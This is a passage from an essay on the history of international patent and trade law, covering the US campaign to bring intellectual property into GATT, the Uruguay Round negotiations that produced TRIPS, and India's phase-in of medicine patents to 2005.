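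Because of the last step, countries that agreed on little else could accept the treaty. Brazil could join and still refuse patents on medicines, and the Soviet Union could keep its inventors' certificates. North Korea deposited its accession in April 1980, and South Korea followed in May 1984. A member could also opt out of part of the system, as South Korea did with the optional preliminary examination of applications. The treaty saved inventors and patent offices work without requiring any government to decide that patents were good for development.

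Inventors filed 687 international applications in the last seven months of 1978 and 4,713 in 1982, by WIPO's count, but the benefits were uneven. The US patent office received about 39% of the 1982 applications, while Brazil's received about 22 applications in all. Still, Brazil lost little by belonging, because it could decide which inventions to protect and for how long.

Even this treaty took nearly twelve years from proposal to first use. It needed eight ratifications, including four from countries with a lot of patent activity. This slowed its entry into force but meant that several of the most important countries were members from the start.

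### A fair demand or a threat to the system

Supporters of the Paris revision could argue that developing countries were asking for a freedom the older members had once had. The Netherlands and Switzerland had joined without a patent law, and in 1883 each member could set its own terms for requiring owners to work their patents. Limits on that freedom were added between 1900 and 1958, before most of the African members were independent. An exclusive licence would have restored part of it, for developing countries only. Most of Group B was prepared to accept this in Nairobi, so it is hard to call the demand extreme.

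Opponents could reply that the system worked and that exclusive licences would damage it. Adolf reports that developed countries argued more generally that private investors needed a fair return on the risk of developing new technology. They also said stronger protection would eventually encourage invention in developing countries. An exclusive licence might have kept technology out, because running a factory usually takes know-how that is not in the patent, and a company that had lost its market would have little reason to share it. The Australian and New Zealand complaint gave some support to the fear that an exception for poor countries would spread to richer ones.

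The refusal is hard to justify as a defence of the whole patent system, since the exception covered only some patents in some countries. But developing countries probably expected too much from exclusive licences. India built a large pharmaceutical industry without them by changing what its patents covered. The Paris Convention already let every member do the same. For countries that wanted cheap medicines, that freedom was more useful than the deal they nearly got in Nairobi.

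## 1978–1989: the United States moves intellectual property into trade talks

In 1978, two years before the conference to revise the Paris Convention opened, the United States asked the members of the GATT to agree on a code against counterfeit goods. Most were not interested. In April 1989 they agreed to go much further and negotiate standards for patents, copyright and the other main kinds of IP as part of a general trade deal. By then the US government had shown that it would put tariffs on a country that refused to change its patent law.

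### The counterfeiting code

Adrian Otten, who worked on IP at the GATT secretariat, describes the 1978 draft code in Watal and Taubman's *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (2015), a collection of accounts by people who took part in the TRIPS talks. The code aimed to stop counterfeit trademarked goods at the border. It did not cover pirated books or records, and it would have bound only the countries that signed it. When the Tokyo Round of trade talks ended in 1979, only the United States and the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the EU, supported the code, and it was not adopted.

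The United States tried again in 1982, with support from Canada, the EC and Japan. Ministers could not agree on the draft and asked for a study. At the end of 1985 an expert group reported that trade in counterfeits was growing and that there was a case for more international action, but its members disagreed on whether the GATT was the right place for it. After seven years of discussion, governments had not agreed even on counterfeits, which few of them would defend.

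Developing countries had opposed the code because they regarded IP as WIPO's business. Their opposition may have been a mistake. *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* (Drahos and Braithwaite 2004), a briefing for the British group The Corner House, reports that the code's failure led important companies to consider much more ambitious ways of linking IP to trade. But some of those companies would probably have wanted more than a border code anyway, because such a code was of little use to a drug company whose competitors were copying its products legally.

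### What the GATT offered

By the early 1980s, American companies had little reason to expect stronger rules from WIPO. Its conference in Geneva and Nairobi was discussing how to loosen patent rights, and the United States was often isolated there. Jayashree Watal, who negotiated for India in 1989 and 1990, suggests in *WTO TRIPS Agreement* (Watal, 2025) that the rich countries were alarmed by a body where each country has one vote.

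Voting cannot fully explain why the United States moved intellectual property into trade talks, because the industrial countries had been able to block changes they disliked. But at WIPO they could not make other countries accept stronger rules or comply with the rules they had accepted. Carlos Correa, who led the commission that instructed Argentina's negotiators, recalls in the South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025) that American lawyers said the WIPO treaties "lacked teeth".

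The GATT appealed to the United States mainly because it could offer other members trade concessions in return for protecting intellectual property. In the 1970s, people and companies from developing countries held about 1% of the world's patents, so an offer at WIPO to better protect Thai inventions was worth little to Thailand. In trade talks, the United States could offer to buy more Thai textiles instead.

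The GATT's other attraction was that it could authorise retaliation. A government could still block a case against itself, but a new round of talks could strengthen the procedure for settling disputes. In January 1989 a GATT panel also showed that it could handle a complicated IP case. It ruled for the EC against the United States, the country that most wanted IP in the GATT. The panel found that a US procedure for keeping out imports that infringed American patents treated foreign goods worse than domestic ones in six ways.

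### Pfizer and IBM

Worries about American decline helped the companies' case. The US trade deficit grew from $31 billion in 1980 to $170 billion in 1987. Many Americans thought the GATT worked well for ordinary manufactured goods, where the United States was losing ground, and badly for farming, services and IP, where it was strong. Foreign copying was at most part of the problem. Otten points out that the dollar nearly doubled between 1978 and 1985, which would have hurt American exporters whatever other countries did about patents.

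Drahos and Braithwaite, who are severe critics of TRIPS but interviewed many of the people involved, give most of the credit for the trade strategy to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was losing sales in developing countries such as India, where local firms could legally make its drugs. These markets were never much more than 10–12% of its sales, but Indian firms had also begun to export. In July 1982 the head of Pfizer's international business accused eight governments, including those of Canada, Italy and Spain, of taking American inventions, in a *New York Times* article titled "Stealing From The Mind".

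Pfizer's chief executive, Edmund Pratt, became chair of the business committee that advised the US Trade Representative, the official in charge of trade negotiations, in 1981. The committee's IP task force, led by John Opel of IBM, recommended that the government seek a binding IP code in the next GATT round. Because that would take years, the task force also recommended negotiating with countries one at a time in the meantime and threatening trade sanctions against those that did not improve their laws.

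### Chips and the limits of reciprocity

Computer chips were an early test of how quickly pressure from one country could change laws elsewhere. American chip makers were losing the market for memory chips to Japanese companies and blamed copying, although Correa says they were losing because the Japanese had improved the manufacturing equipment. In 1984 Congress passed the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act, which created a new right over the layout of a chip. Foreign designers could get this right only if their own country gave Americans comparable protection. Japan passed its own chip law in 1985, and in December 1986 the EC ordered its members to do the same.

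States adopted WIPO's treaty on chip layouts in Washington in 1989, after negotiations in which Correa also took part. The United States and Japan, the two largest chip producers, objected to some of its clauses, and it never entered into force. The treaty therefore had no legal effect of its own, whereas a national law with a reciprocity clause had already spread to the main producing countries in about two years.

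But chips were an unusually easy case. Only a few countries made them in large numbers, and most had no older law on chip layouts to rewrite. Japan and Europe also had chip makers that wanted protection in the American market. None of this was true of medicines. India's drug companies had few inventions to protect in the United States, so a reciprocal American patent law would not have hurt them much. (The members of the Paris Convention had rejected reciprocity partly for this reason.) To change Indian patent law, the United States had to threaten something India wanted, such as its exports' access to the American market.

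### Section 301 and tariff preferences

The Trade and Tariff Act of 1984 amended Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act so that the president could retaliate against a country for failing to protect American IP. The US Trade Representative could investigate a country in response to a company's petition or on its own initiative. If negotiations then failed, the president could raise tariffs on the country's goods or withdraw other trade benefits.

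The act also let the president consider a country's IP record when deciding whether it should keep its tariff preferences. Since 1976 the United States had let developing countries export many goods to it duty-free, and by 1984 the scheme covered about 3,000 products from 140 countries and territories. According to Drahos and Braithwaite, Mexico lost preferences worth $50 million in 1987 and Thailand lost $165 million in 1989, while Singapore got a favourable package in 1987 after improving its copyright protection. Some developing countries protested in the GATT that the IP condition was alien to the scheme's purpose, which was to help them export more. But the United States had granted the preferences voluntarily, so withdrawing them was easier to defend than imposing a punitive tariff.

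In 1988 Congress added Special 301, which requires the Trade Representative to name countries that do not protect American IP adequately. Countries with minor failings go on a watch list, those with more serious failings go on a priority watch list, and the worst offenders become "priority foreign countries", which leads to an investigation and possibly sanctions. Under the original Section 301, a country might hear nothing until someone brought a case. Special 301 gave governments a regular deadline, and many hurried to amend a law or arrest some pirates before the next review.

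In 1984 the EC adopted its own version of Section 301, which it used against Indonesia and Thailand over pirated records.

### South Korea, Brazil and India

The US Trade Representative opened a case against South Korea on 4 November 1985, and the two governments signed an agreement on 28 August 1986, less than ten months later. Notes in the Corner House briefing call it the first significant bilateral agreement on IP. South Korea agreed to protect American patents and trademarks, jail pirates and open its market to American copyright and patent products. A former US negotiator told Drahos and Braithwaite that the agreement became the blueprint for others and for the GATT talks. The EC later suspended South Korea's tariff preferences because South Korea had not protected European companies well enough.

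Brazil held out longer. It granted no patents on medicines, and in 1987 the United States opened a Section 301 case to change that. On 20 October 1988 President Reagan imposed tariff increases on Brazilian paper products, some medicines and consumer electronics, which Drahos and Braithwaite put at $39 million. This was a small sum for an economy of Brazil's size, but the United States accounted for almost a quarter of Brazil's trade, and the tariffs more or less closed the American market to the listed goods. Brazil complained to the GATT that the tariffs were illegal, and the American trade lawyer John Jackson agreed that they clearly violated GATT rules.

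In 1990 the Brazilian government began drafting a new patent law, and the United States lifted its tariffs that July. The tariffs had taken 21 months to produce a promise of a new law. The American government praised Brazil for enacting a modern patent law in 1996, about nine years after the United States opened the case and more than a year after TRIPS entered into force. The measured speed of unilateral pressure therefore depends on whether the endpoint is the concession or the law. The ten months given for South Korea cover only the time to its concession.

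India appeared on the first Special 301 list in 1989, and according to Watal it has been on the list every year since. She says the Indian government began to analyse IP seriously as a trade question only in May 1989, because of the listing. India and the other GATT members had already agreed in April to negotiate IP standards, so the listing can hardly explain why India gave way, though the threat of being listed may have contributed.

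The United States rarely carried out its threats. It brought eleven Section 301 cases over IP between 1985 and 1994, and only the Brazilian one ended in tariffs. Tariffs could also hurt American companies with factories in Brazil, which limited how often the government could use them. The cases still made a multilateral agreement easier to reach. Countries that had already changed their laws for the United States had less reason to oppose the same rules in the GATT, and those that feared further cases could hope that an agreement would stop them.

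### A legal text from three business groups

The United States needed the support of Europe and Japan before the GATT members could negotiate on IP. In 1986 the US Trade Representative complained to American executives that the governments of other rich countries were "under no pressure from their industry". That March, Pratt and Opel founded the Intellectual Property Committee, a group of thirteen large American companies that included Merck, DuPont, General Motors and Hewlett-Packard. Its delegations visited Europe in June and Japan in August to ask companies there to lobby their governments.

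European officials had struggled to agree on common IP rules among the EC's own members, and they wanted the GATT to deal with counterfeits first. In May 1987 UNICE, the European employers' federation, objected that this was too narrow. By mid-1988, according to Otten's chapter in Watal and Taubman, the EC had accepted the American position that the talks should cover standards for IP rights themselves.

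On 14 June 1988 the Intellectual Property Committee, UNICE and the Japanese business federation Keidanren published a joint text of almost 100 pages, the *Basic Framework of GATT Provisions on Intellectual Property*. It called for patents on products and processes in every field, although a WIPO study that year found that 49 of the 98 members of the Paris Convention excluded medicines from patent protection and 35 excluded food. It also called for copyright in computer programs, which only about 20 countries granted under their copyright laws. In October the United States submitted its own detailed proposal to the GATT negotiators, including legal wording on patents, trademarks, copyright, trade secrets and chips.

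Watal says the business text was very close to what became TRIPS, and Correa thinks there would have been no agreement without the drug companies. But the companies' governments disagreed with one another, and in 1990 the United States, the EC and Japan still could not write a joint draft. The companies had assumed that the agreement would at first be a code for willing countries, and that developing countries would join later in return for incentives. TRIPS went further and eventually bound every member of the WTO.

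### Punta del Este: a mandate with two readings

In April 1986 the US government announced that it wanted the next trade round to produce both a counterfeiting code and a broader IP agreement. Later that month, ministers from the other rich countries accepted IP as a subject, provided the talks kept to its "trade-related aspects". Many developing countries still opposed even the code. That September, ministers met at Punta del Este in Uruguay to open the Uruguay Round and adopted a compromise from informal talks led by Colombia and Switzerland.

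The compromise had three paragraphs. One called for a framework of rules on counterfeit goods, and another protected WIPO's work on the same subjects. The most important one said that negotiators should clarify GATT provisions and "elaborate as appropriate new rules and disciplines". The United States thought this allowed a full agreement on IP, but developing countries thought they had agreed only to talk about counterfeits, and they held to this position for more than two years. Watal recalls that India had focused mainly on keeping services out of the GATT at Punta del Este.

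The negotiating group met eleven times between March 1987 and November 1988, according to the document list in IPMall's *TRIPS History*. It spent much of this time on what its mandate meant. In 1987 the United States proposed signing the counterfeiting code as an early result, but the other delegations did not accept. Accepting might have helped developing countries argue that the group had fulfilled its mandate, though the United States would certainly have disagreed.

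### India's and Brazil's case

India and Brazil led a group of ten developing countries that wanted to keep IP standards out of the GATT. They argued that WIPO was the proper forum for standards, and that UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, should handle technology transfer. Many developing countries also considered IP law only marginally related to trade, since each country had to balance the interests of its own inventors and consumers.

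They also had an economic argument. Developing countries carried out about 6% of the world's research and development, and Brazil's ambassador, Rubens Ricupero, said the real purpose of the proposals was to freeze the rich countries' advantage. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati, quoted in the foreword to Sen's *Negotiating the TRIPs Agreement* (2001), argued that lower tariffs can benefit both sides while royalties go from one side to the other, and that the GATT should not be used to collect them.

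The companies answered that weak IP laws were themselves a trade barrier. If cheap copies of a drug already filled the Indian market, the company that had invented it could not sell there. They had a point, but the same argument applies to many domestic laws that reduce foreign companies' sales. India and Brazil probably had the better argument about what the GATT was for.

It did not help them much, because the other side was not relying on the argument. Sen, who is critical of how India handled the talks, writes that the United States would probably have rejected the whole Uruguay Round without an IP agreement. He asks why India missed the signs of this from Washington, and why it did not open serious negotiations at WIPO to take some pressure off the trade talks. An offer there would at least have made the claim that WIPO was the right forum more credible. But the United States had little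 reason to accept one after the Paris revision failed.

### Montreal and the April 1989 decision

Ministers met in Montreal in December 1988 to review the round, six weeks after the United States had put its tariffs on Brazil. Correa, who was there, remembers developing countries being told that there would be no concessions on agriculture or textiles without IP. According to Otten, ministers also worried that the trading system might not survive if the round failed. If developing countries refused to negotiate, the United States could still press its demands through Special 301. Some of them, especially those that depended most on exports, began to change their position.

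The meeting nevertheless broke down over agriculture. The main Latin American farm exporters decided that the rich countries were offering too little, and ministers put on hold the results they had already reached in twelve other areas. Linking IP to trade gave the United States leverage, but it also let a dispute about farm products delay everything else. The head of the GATT, Arthur Dunkel, spent the next four months assembling a package that everyone could accept.

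The April 1989 decision on IP closely followed a text that a Turkish minister, Yusuf Özal, had prepared in Montreal. It allowed negotiations on standards for IP rights, how countries should enforce those rights, and how to settle disputes between governments. Developing countries received an agenda item on transition periods and a promise that the talks would consider their development and technology goals. The decision also stressed the need to settle IP disputes through multilateral procedures. Japan and most other rich countries wanted this as well, because they too disliked Section 301.

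Negotiators took two years and seven months to agree on what the Punta del Este mandate covered. India and Brazil caused much of the delay, but the EC also contributed, since it did not fully support the American position until mid-1988. Catherine Field, a legal adviser to the US delegation, writes in Watal and Taubman's book that the delay gave trade officials time to learn about IP and IP officials time to learn about trade. The ministers left open whether the results would become part of the GATT, so India and Brazil had not yet lost on that point.

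## 1989–1994: how the TRIPS Agreement was concluded

After ministers settled the scope of the IP talks in April 1989, negotiators needed two years and eight months to produce a nearly complete text. Governments then took another two years and four months to sign it, largely because they were still negotiating other parts of the trade round, above all farming.

### Five drafts and a composite

The negotiating group met seventeen times between May 1989 and November 1990, according to the list of documents at IPMall. It began by comparing governments' proposals with the existing treaties. *Wiggle Rooms* (Singh, 2003), a comparison of the IP and services talks, reports that a checklist by the GATT secretariat contained more than 500 points of difference at the end of 1989.

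Between late March and mid-May 1990, the EC, the United States, Switzerland, Japan and a group of fourteen developing countries each put forward a draft. The fourteen, including India, Brazil and China, offered patents in every field of technology. But under their draft, anyone who wanted to make a patented food or medicine would have received a licence automatically, and each country would have decided how long its patents lasted. Only the rules on counterfeit and pirated goods would have gone into the GATT. Watal recalls that the group did not defend this draft very effectively once the talks became technical. Several Latin American members cared more about farming and did not want to look like hardliners.

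In June the chairman, Swedish ambassador Lars Anell, combined the drafts into one text of about 100 pages, with the competing versions in square brackets. He revised it six times by late November. Piragibe Tarragô, Brazil's negotiator, writes in Watal and Taubman that Anell "duly noted" the fourteen countries' objections but let the rich countries settle their own differences first. This may have been the quickest way to get a text, since the rich countries disagreed about a lot. It also meant developing countries were often trying to amend wording that the most powerful members had already agreed on.

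Singh attributes part of India and Brazil's weakness in the negotiations to their long refusal to discuss IP standards before 1989. By the time they agreed to do so, the other side was more united and wanted more than it had in 1986.

They still won some important points. The United States wanted to allow compulsory licences only on a few narrow grounds. Watal, then negotiating for India, knew that US government agencies regularly used patented inventions without asking the owner. India therefore proposed a single article that would apply the same conditions to compulsory licences and government use. The EC, Canada and Japan supported this, which left the United States isolated. The final article does not limit the grounds on which a country may grant a licence, but it sets conditions the country must follow.

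### Brussels, December 1990

Ministers met in Brussels in December 1990 to finish the whole round. In the IP text they received, the wording on trademarks, designs and enforcement was largely agreed, but about 25 substantive questions were still open, including whether the agreement should be part of the GATT and most of the main questions on patents.

The IP negotiators were making some progress, mainly on geographical names, when the farm talks collapsed. The Latin American farm exporters thought, as they had in Montreal two years earlier, that they were being offered too little. According to Adrian Otten of the GATT secretariat, Argentina's minister burst into the IP negotiators' meeting room to stop them from working.

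Farming was the immediate reason the meeting failed, but the failure probably didn't delay the IP talks much at first. The negotiators could hardly have settled 25 questions in a few days, and some of the hardest took most of the following autumn.

### The Dunkel draft

By the time intensive talks resumed in autumn 1991, India had accepted that it would have to grant patents on medicines themselves, and so had Brazil's new government. The argument was now about how soon they would have to start, which older drugs the rules would cover and when a government could override a patent. Anell worked with groups of ten developed and ten developing countries, or five of each for the hardest subjects, and reported back to everyone else.

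Negotiators in another group solved the problem of where to put the agreement by proposing a new trade organisation. It would have an IP agreement alongside the GATT and an agreement on services, with one system for settling disputes under all three. India and Brazil had wanted the IP standards to go to WIPO, but by then, Watal writes, developing countries had realised that the content of the standards mattered far more than which organisation held them.

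The IP talks ended in the early hours of 19 December 1991. Anell had to decide three remaining points himself: whether place names for spirits would get the same extra protection as those for wines, how long the transition periods would be, and some details of the special arrangements for medicines and farm chemicals. The next day Arthur Dunkel, the head of the GATT, published a draft agreement of about 440 pages covering the entire Uruguay Round. Singh reports that about 95% of the IP part was considered negotiated.

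Governments changed very little of the text afterwards. In autumn 1993 the United States asked for five amendments, including more protection for drugs and shorter transition periods for enforcement. Many other governments also disliked parts of the text but thought it too dangerous to reopen. In the end they made two substantive changes. One restricted compulsory licences on semiconductor technology, at the request of the United States. The other, which Canada and many developing countries wanted, suspended for five years any complaint that a country had followed the rules but still deprived another of an expected benefit.

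### Waiting for the farm deal

In November 1992 the United States and the EC reached a compromise on farm subsidies at Blair House in Washington. France objected, and the two sides did not settle the final version until December 1993. Governments also had to negotiate their individual commitments on tariffs and services. Singh writes that a transatlantic dispute over film and television nearly caused the round to collapse at the last minute.

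American law set the deadlines for the negotiations. Under a procedure called fast track, Congress agreed to vote on a trade agreement as a whole and without amendments, provided the president concluded it by a certain date. Without this procedure, other governments would have risked making concessions only for Congress to reopen the deal. Ministers had chosen to meet in Brussels in December 1990 partly because the president's authority was due to expire the following year. When that meeting failed, Congress allowed an extension to 1993, and then extended the authority again. The last extension, Public Law 103-49 (cited in Cobb 1994, *A Guide to the New GATT Agreement*), required the president to notify Congress by 15 December 1993 and sign the agreement by 15 April 1994.

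Negotiators worked until the early morning of 15 December 1993, and ministers signed in Marrakesh on 15 April 1994. Two earlier deadlines had passed without an agreement, so a deadline was not enough on its own. The December deadline helped because the farm dispute was nearly over. Negotiators also met it by postponing some of the hardest questions, including basic telecommunications, on which talks lasted until 1997.

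In the seven years and seven months between the Punta del Este mandate and Marrakesh, governments argued about the scope of the IP talks for about 31 months, drafted for 32 and waited for the rest of the round for 28. Otten explains that many governments would not explicitly agree to the patent rules until they knew what they were getting in other areas, so a separate IP treaty would not necessarily have been ready in December 1991, when drafting ended. Without the farm and textile talks, governments would have had less to wait for, but India and Brazil would have had much less reason to accept the text.

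### When a country signs

Trade linkage can persuade a government to accept rules that it would refuse on their own. Suppose that G is what a country gains from the trade parts of a package, C is what the IP rules cost it, and R is what it can expect if it stays out. A government that cares only about these amounts signs if

G − C > R.

An offer of better market access raises the gains from the package (G). A longer transition period lowers its costs (C), because they begin later. A threat of sanctions lowers the value of refusing (R) without making the package any better.

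Velmora, an invented country, exports clothing and sugar and makes cheap copies of foreign medicines. Patents on medicines would cost it $500 million a year. The trade package would bring it $400 million, mostly from clothing. If Velmora stays out and nobody punishes it, it neither gains nor loses.

| What is on the table | Signing | Staying out | Velmora's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP rules only | −500 | 0 | Refuse |
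| IP rules and trade gains of 400 | −100 | 0 | Refuse |
| The same, with an even chance of tariffs that would cost 240 | −100 | −120 | Sign |
| The same, and staying out also forfeits existing trade rights worth 600 | −100 | −720 | Sign |
| The same, with a phase-in that cuts the average IP cost to 350 | 50 | −720 | Sign |

In the third and fourth rows, Velmora signs an agreement that leaves it worse off than before anyone proposed it. In the last row, the agreement leaves it slightly better off, and it would have signed without any threat. An outsider who knew only that Velmora had signed could not tell which of these had happened.

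For India and several other Asian countries, the main trade gain was in textiles. Rich countries had long used quotas to limit imports of cloth and clothing, and in the Uruguay Round they promised to end them by 2005. Developing countries that had not granted patents on medicines had to start doing so in the same year, and Otten writes that the matching dates were no coincidence. But the importing countries could keep about half of the quotas until the final day, which delayed much of the gain.

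Brazil and Argentina wanted concessions on farm trade. Tarragô says that the Brazilian government that took office in 1990 regarded patents on medicines as more or less inevitable and tried to get something in the farm talks in exchange for accepting them. A Brazilian industry association estimated that a new patent law would immediately add more than $500 million to the country's import bill. The estimate is only a rough measure of C and came from companies that opposed the change, but it shows that Brazil's negotiators knew they were giving up something valuable.

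In April 1992, in a dispute over patents, the United States withdrew tariff preferences from about $60 million of Indian exports, mainly medicines and chemicals. This was a small part of India's trade. The Indian government was more worried about garments, whose exporters asked why they should suffer for a patent dispute. The withdrawal made the threat to garment exports more believable. It cannot explain the contents of the Dunkel draft, which had come out four months earlier, and India did not change its patent law in response. At most, it made India less willing to reject the whole package.

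Actual governments could not calculate this so precisely. They had to guess how much medicine prices would rise and whether rich countries would keep their promises on farming. The legal scholar Peter Drahos told Fries (2016) in an interview that many developing countries did not fully understand what the IP rules would mean for them. If he is right, some of them greatly underestimated C when they signed.

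### All agreements or none

Linkage works only if a country cannot take the trade gains without accepting the IP rules. In the Tokyo Round, countries could often accept some results and refuse others, because several were separate codes that bound only the countries that signed them. If TRIPS had been such a code, Velmora would have refused it, taken its $400 million and been better off than under any version of the package. The Uruguay Round was instead a "single undertaking", which meant that a country had to accept or reject all the agreements together, apart from a few minor ones.

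A country could now refuse only by rejecting the whole package, but it would then keep the rights it already had under the GATT of 1947, including low American and European tariffs. Amending the old treaty would not have removed this option. The Geneva trade bulletin SUNS (1990) explained that amendments bound only the members that accepted them. If the change was fundamental, the others could at most be invited to leave, and the treaty had no rule for terminating it.

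The solution was a new treaty, GATT 1994, which is part of the WTO package. It repeats most of the old agreement but is legally separate from it. The large trading powers could join the new treaty and withdraw from the old one, after which they would have no obligations under either to a country that had stayed only in the old one. Otten confirms that a government that did not join would have lost its existing trade rights. For Velmora, that loss is the $600 million in the fourth row, which is a much stronger reason to sign than the tariffs.

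*US to Give Notice to Quit GATT 1947* (Raghavan, 1994) reported in November 1994 that the United States would give the required 60 days' notice of withdrawal from GATT 1947 as soon as Congress approved the new agreements. Every other government in the preparatory talks wanted the old and new treaties to overlap for a while, and ministers had given late joiners two years to complete their formalities. Raghavan's sources thought the United States mainly wanted to get rid of pending trade disputes, so the quick withdrawal was not necessarily meant to push other countries into TRIPS, though it would have had that effect.

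Congress approved the package in early December. According to *The New Dispute Settlement*, the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada accepted the WTO Agreement on 30 December 1994, two days before it entered into force. None of them could use the new trade rules without accepting TRIPS, so it covered the four largest traders from the start. The Paris Convention had taken 19 years to cover the four most important industrial countries of its time.

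The plan for the new organisation entered the package only in the last days before the Dunkel draft, after developing countries had already conceded most of the IP text. The threat of losing existing trade rights therefore helps to explain why almost nobody stayed out, but it explains little about why the IP rules were so strict.

### What TRIPS requires

TRIPS incorporates the main rules of the Paris and Berne conventions and adds minimum standards. It also requires national treatment and "most-favoured-nation" treatment. Under the second requirement, an IP advantage that a member gives to one country's citizens must generally go to every other member's citizens too.

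| Right | Minimum protection |
|---|---|
| Patents | 20 years from filing, for products and processes in all fields of technology |
| Copyright | In general, the author's life plus 50 years; computer programs count as literary works |
| Trademarks | Registration for seven years at a time, renewable without limit |
| Industrial designs | 10 years |
| Chip layouts | 10 years |
| Trade secrets | As long as the information is secret and has value for that reason |
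| Geographical names | Protection against misleading use, with stricter rules for wines and spirits |

Countries can still refuse to patent plants, animals and methods of medical treatment, though they must protect new plant varieties in some way. A government can grant a compulsory licence on a medicine, but the applicant normally has to ask the owner for a licence first and has to pay the owner. The licence must mainly supply the domestic market, and it cannot be exclusive. In Nairobi in 1981, developing countries had nearly won the right to grant exclusive compulsory licences, but in 1994 they accepted a ban on them.

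The rules on enforcement had no real precedent in international law. Each member must let IP owners go to court, obtain injunctions and damages, and ask customs to stop counterfeit goods. It must also criminalize deliberate trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy on a commercial scale. But members do not have to set up special courts for IP, a concession to poorer countries.

A government that thinks another is breaking the rules first has to ask for talks. If talks don't settle the dispute within 60 days, it can ask for a panel of experts, whose report either side can appeal. The losing country could block a report under the old GATT by voting against it, but under the WTO rules a report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. A losing country that does not comply can lose trade benefits. If sanctions within IP would be ineffective, the winner can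 ask to impose tariffs on goods.

This gave the industrial countries the sanction that WIPO could not offer. Developing countries wanted the dispute settlement system too, because a WTO member must win a case and get authorisation before it retaliates over TRIPS. India had asked for a ban on unilateral measures such as Section 301. It did not get one, and Section 301 remained in force, but India's former chief negotiator, A. V. Ganesan, writes that India was reasonably satisfied with the result.

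### Time in exchange for consent

Every developing country had five years to apply TRIPS. Those that did not yet grant product patents in some field, such as medicines, could wait another five years, until 2005, to introduce them in that field.

In return for the extra five years, these countries had to accept patent applications for medicines and farm chemicals from 1995 and store them until they could examine them, an arrangement lawyers call a mailbox. Suppose a Swiss company applied for an Indian patent on a new drug in 1996, and the drug was ready for sale in 2003. If the company had a patent and marketing approval in another WTO country, and marketing approval in India, India had to give it the exclusive right to sell the drug until it decided on the patent, for up to five years. The company got no such right for a drug it had patented in Switzerland in 1990, and Indian companies could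 go on copying that drug.

The United States had wanted much more. It first asked for exclusive rights for drugs patented since 1986, and later for drugs with a patent in force in 1995. Its negotiators argued that drugs take so long to reach the market that companies would otherwise get little from TRIPS until well after 2005. Switzerland, which had a large drug industry, proposed the narrower version, and the EC supported it as a compromise.

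Ganesan complains that because of the mailbox India did not get "a single day" of transition for medicines. This seems exaggerated, since by the Americans' own reasoning few new drugs could have qualified before about 2002. He had proposed that India give up the extra five years and, in return, owe nothing on applications filed before 2000. He estimated that Indian companies could then have chosen from about 200 more new drugs to copy. His government turned this down because it thought five years was too short to win over parliament and the public. It chose the deal that postponed the difficult vote, though that deal was probably worse for the industry.

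### Coercion or a bargain

Critics and negotiators still disagree about why developing countries accepted the agreement. Drahos and Braithwaite write that the United States used its trade power to crush other countries' resistance. In an article published by GRAIN, Drahos adds that from 1990 the main question was how far the agreement would depart from the companies' 1988 draft. Singh quotes the political scientist Susan Sell, who concluded that the United States got "most of what it wanted". He also lists Carlos Correa among the writers who doubted that developing countries could understand or negotiate such subjects.

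Most of the negotiators in Watal and Taubman describe hard bargaining. Otten argues that many developing countries were already opening their economies, especially after the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, and had begun to see IP as a way to attract foreign investment. They also allied with rich countries on particular points, as India did on compulsory licences. He thinks developing countries got more flexibility by negotiating together than they would have in separate talks with Washington.

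*Defending the Public Interest in TRIPS and the WTO* (Picciotto 2002) is critical of TRIPS but similarly argues that without it, developing countries would have been even more exposed to sanctions and forced bilateral deals. That was a good reason to sign, but it does little to rebut the charge of coercion, since the threats were the main reason the alternative was bad. Velmora, in the third row of the table, is also right to sign.

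The two sides disagree less about India than they appear to. Ganesan defends the outcome and had every reason to present his work as a success, yet he says nobody disputes that American pressure was the main reason India agreed in 1989 to negotiate IP standards. The timing supports him, since India began its main economic reforms only in mid-1991, two years after that concession. Patents on medicines were also very unpopular in India. In November 1993, according to Singh, about half a million farmers protested in Bangalore against the Dunkel draft. An Indian government seems very unlikely to have introduced medicine patents in the 1990s of its own accord.

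Brazil's case is less clear. Its new government wanted a more open economy and expected to change the patent law anyway, which fits the idea of a bargain. But it reached this view while American tariffs on Brazilian goods were in force, so nobody can separate the two causes with much confidence.

Singh compares intellectual property with services, which the same governments negotiated in the same round. India and Brazil opposed both at first, and the United States pushed for both. In services, developing countries obtained an agreement that largely let each of them choose which sectors to open, so American power alone cannot account for how strict TRIPS was. Singh attributes the difference to tactics and to the companies involved. American service industries lost their enthusiasm and wanted exceptions for themselves, while the drug, software and entertainment companies stayed united. However,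 the United States also used its trade sanctions much more for IP than for services, so the comparison does not show how much the sanctions contributed.

The text of TRIPS gives some support to both sides. The companies got what they wanted most, 20-year patents on medicines in every WTO country, backed by trade sanctions. Developing countries influenced the exceptions, the conditions for compulsory licences and the timetable. Pressure seems to have mattered more than negotiation in deciding whether there would be patents on medicines, but less in deciding their terms.

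Neither description fits most African countries well. Watal remembers that they had small delegations and cared more about market access for their exports than about IP. Drahos notes that none of them belonged to the inner circle of the IP talks, although the AIDS epidemic was already spreading. The United States had little need to threaten them over patents, because they received the finished IP rules as part of a trade package that they had little choice but to accept.

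## 1995–2026: TRIPS in force, from phase-in to resistance

TRIPS entered into force on 1 January 1995, but India did not have to grant patents on medicines for another ten years, and the poorest countries still do not have to. Resistance to the rules grew once they began to affect the price of AIDS drugs.

### From the 1986 mandate to India's 2005 law

Most developing countries had to apply TRIPS from 2000. India had until 2005 to introduce patents on medicines themselves, but from 1995 it had to have a "mailbox" for receiving drug patent applications. The government set up the mailbox by decree at the end of 1994, but the decree lapsed and a bill to replace it stalled in the upper house of parliament. The United States complained to the WTO in 1996 and won the following year. India passed a law in March 1999, more than four years late.

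The next deadline went better. Parliament passed the law on medicine patents in March 2005 and backdated it to 1 January.

| Stage | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | September 1986 to April 1994 | 7 years 7 months |
| Entry into force | April 1994 to January 1995 | 8½ months |
| Phase-in of Indian medicine patents | January 1995 to January 2005 | 10 years |
| Total | September 1986 to January 2005 | 18 years 3 months |

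More than half of the 18 years came after the treaty took effect. India's drug industry was the one that had worried Pfizer in the early 1980s, so for the drug companies, the 18 years are probably the fairest measure of how long TRIPS took.

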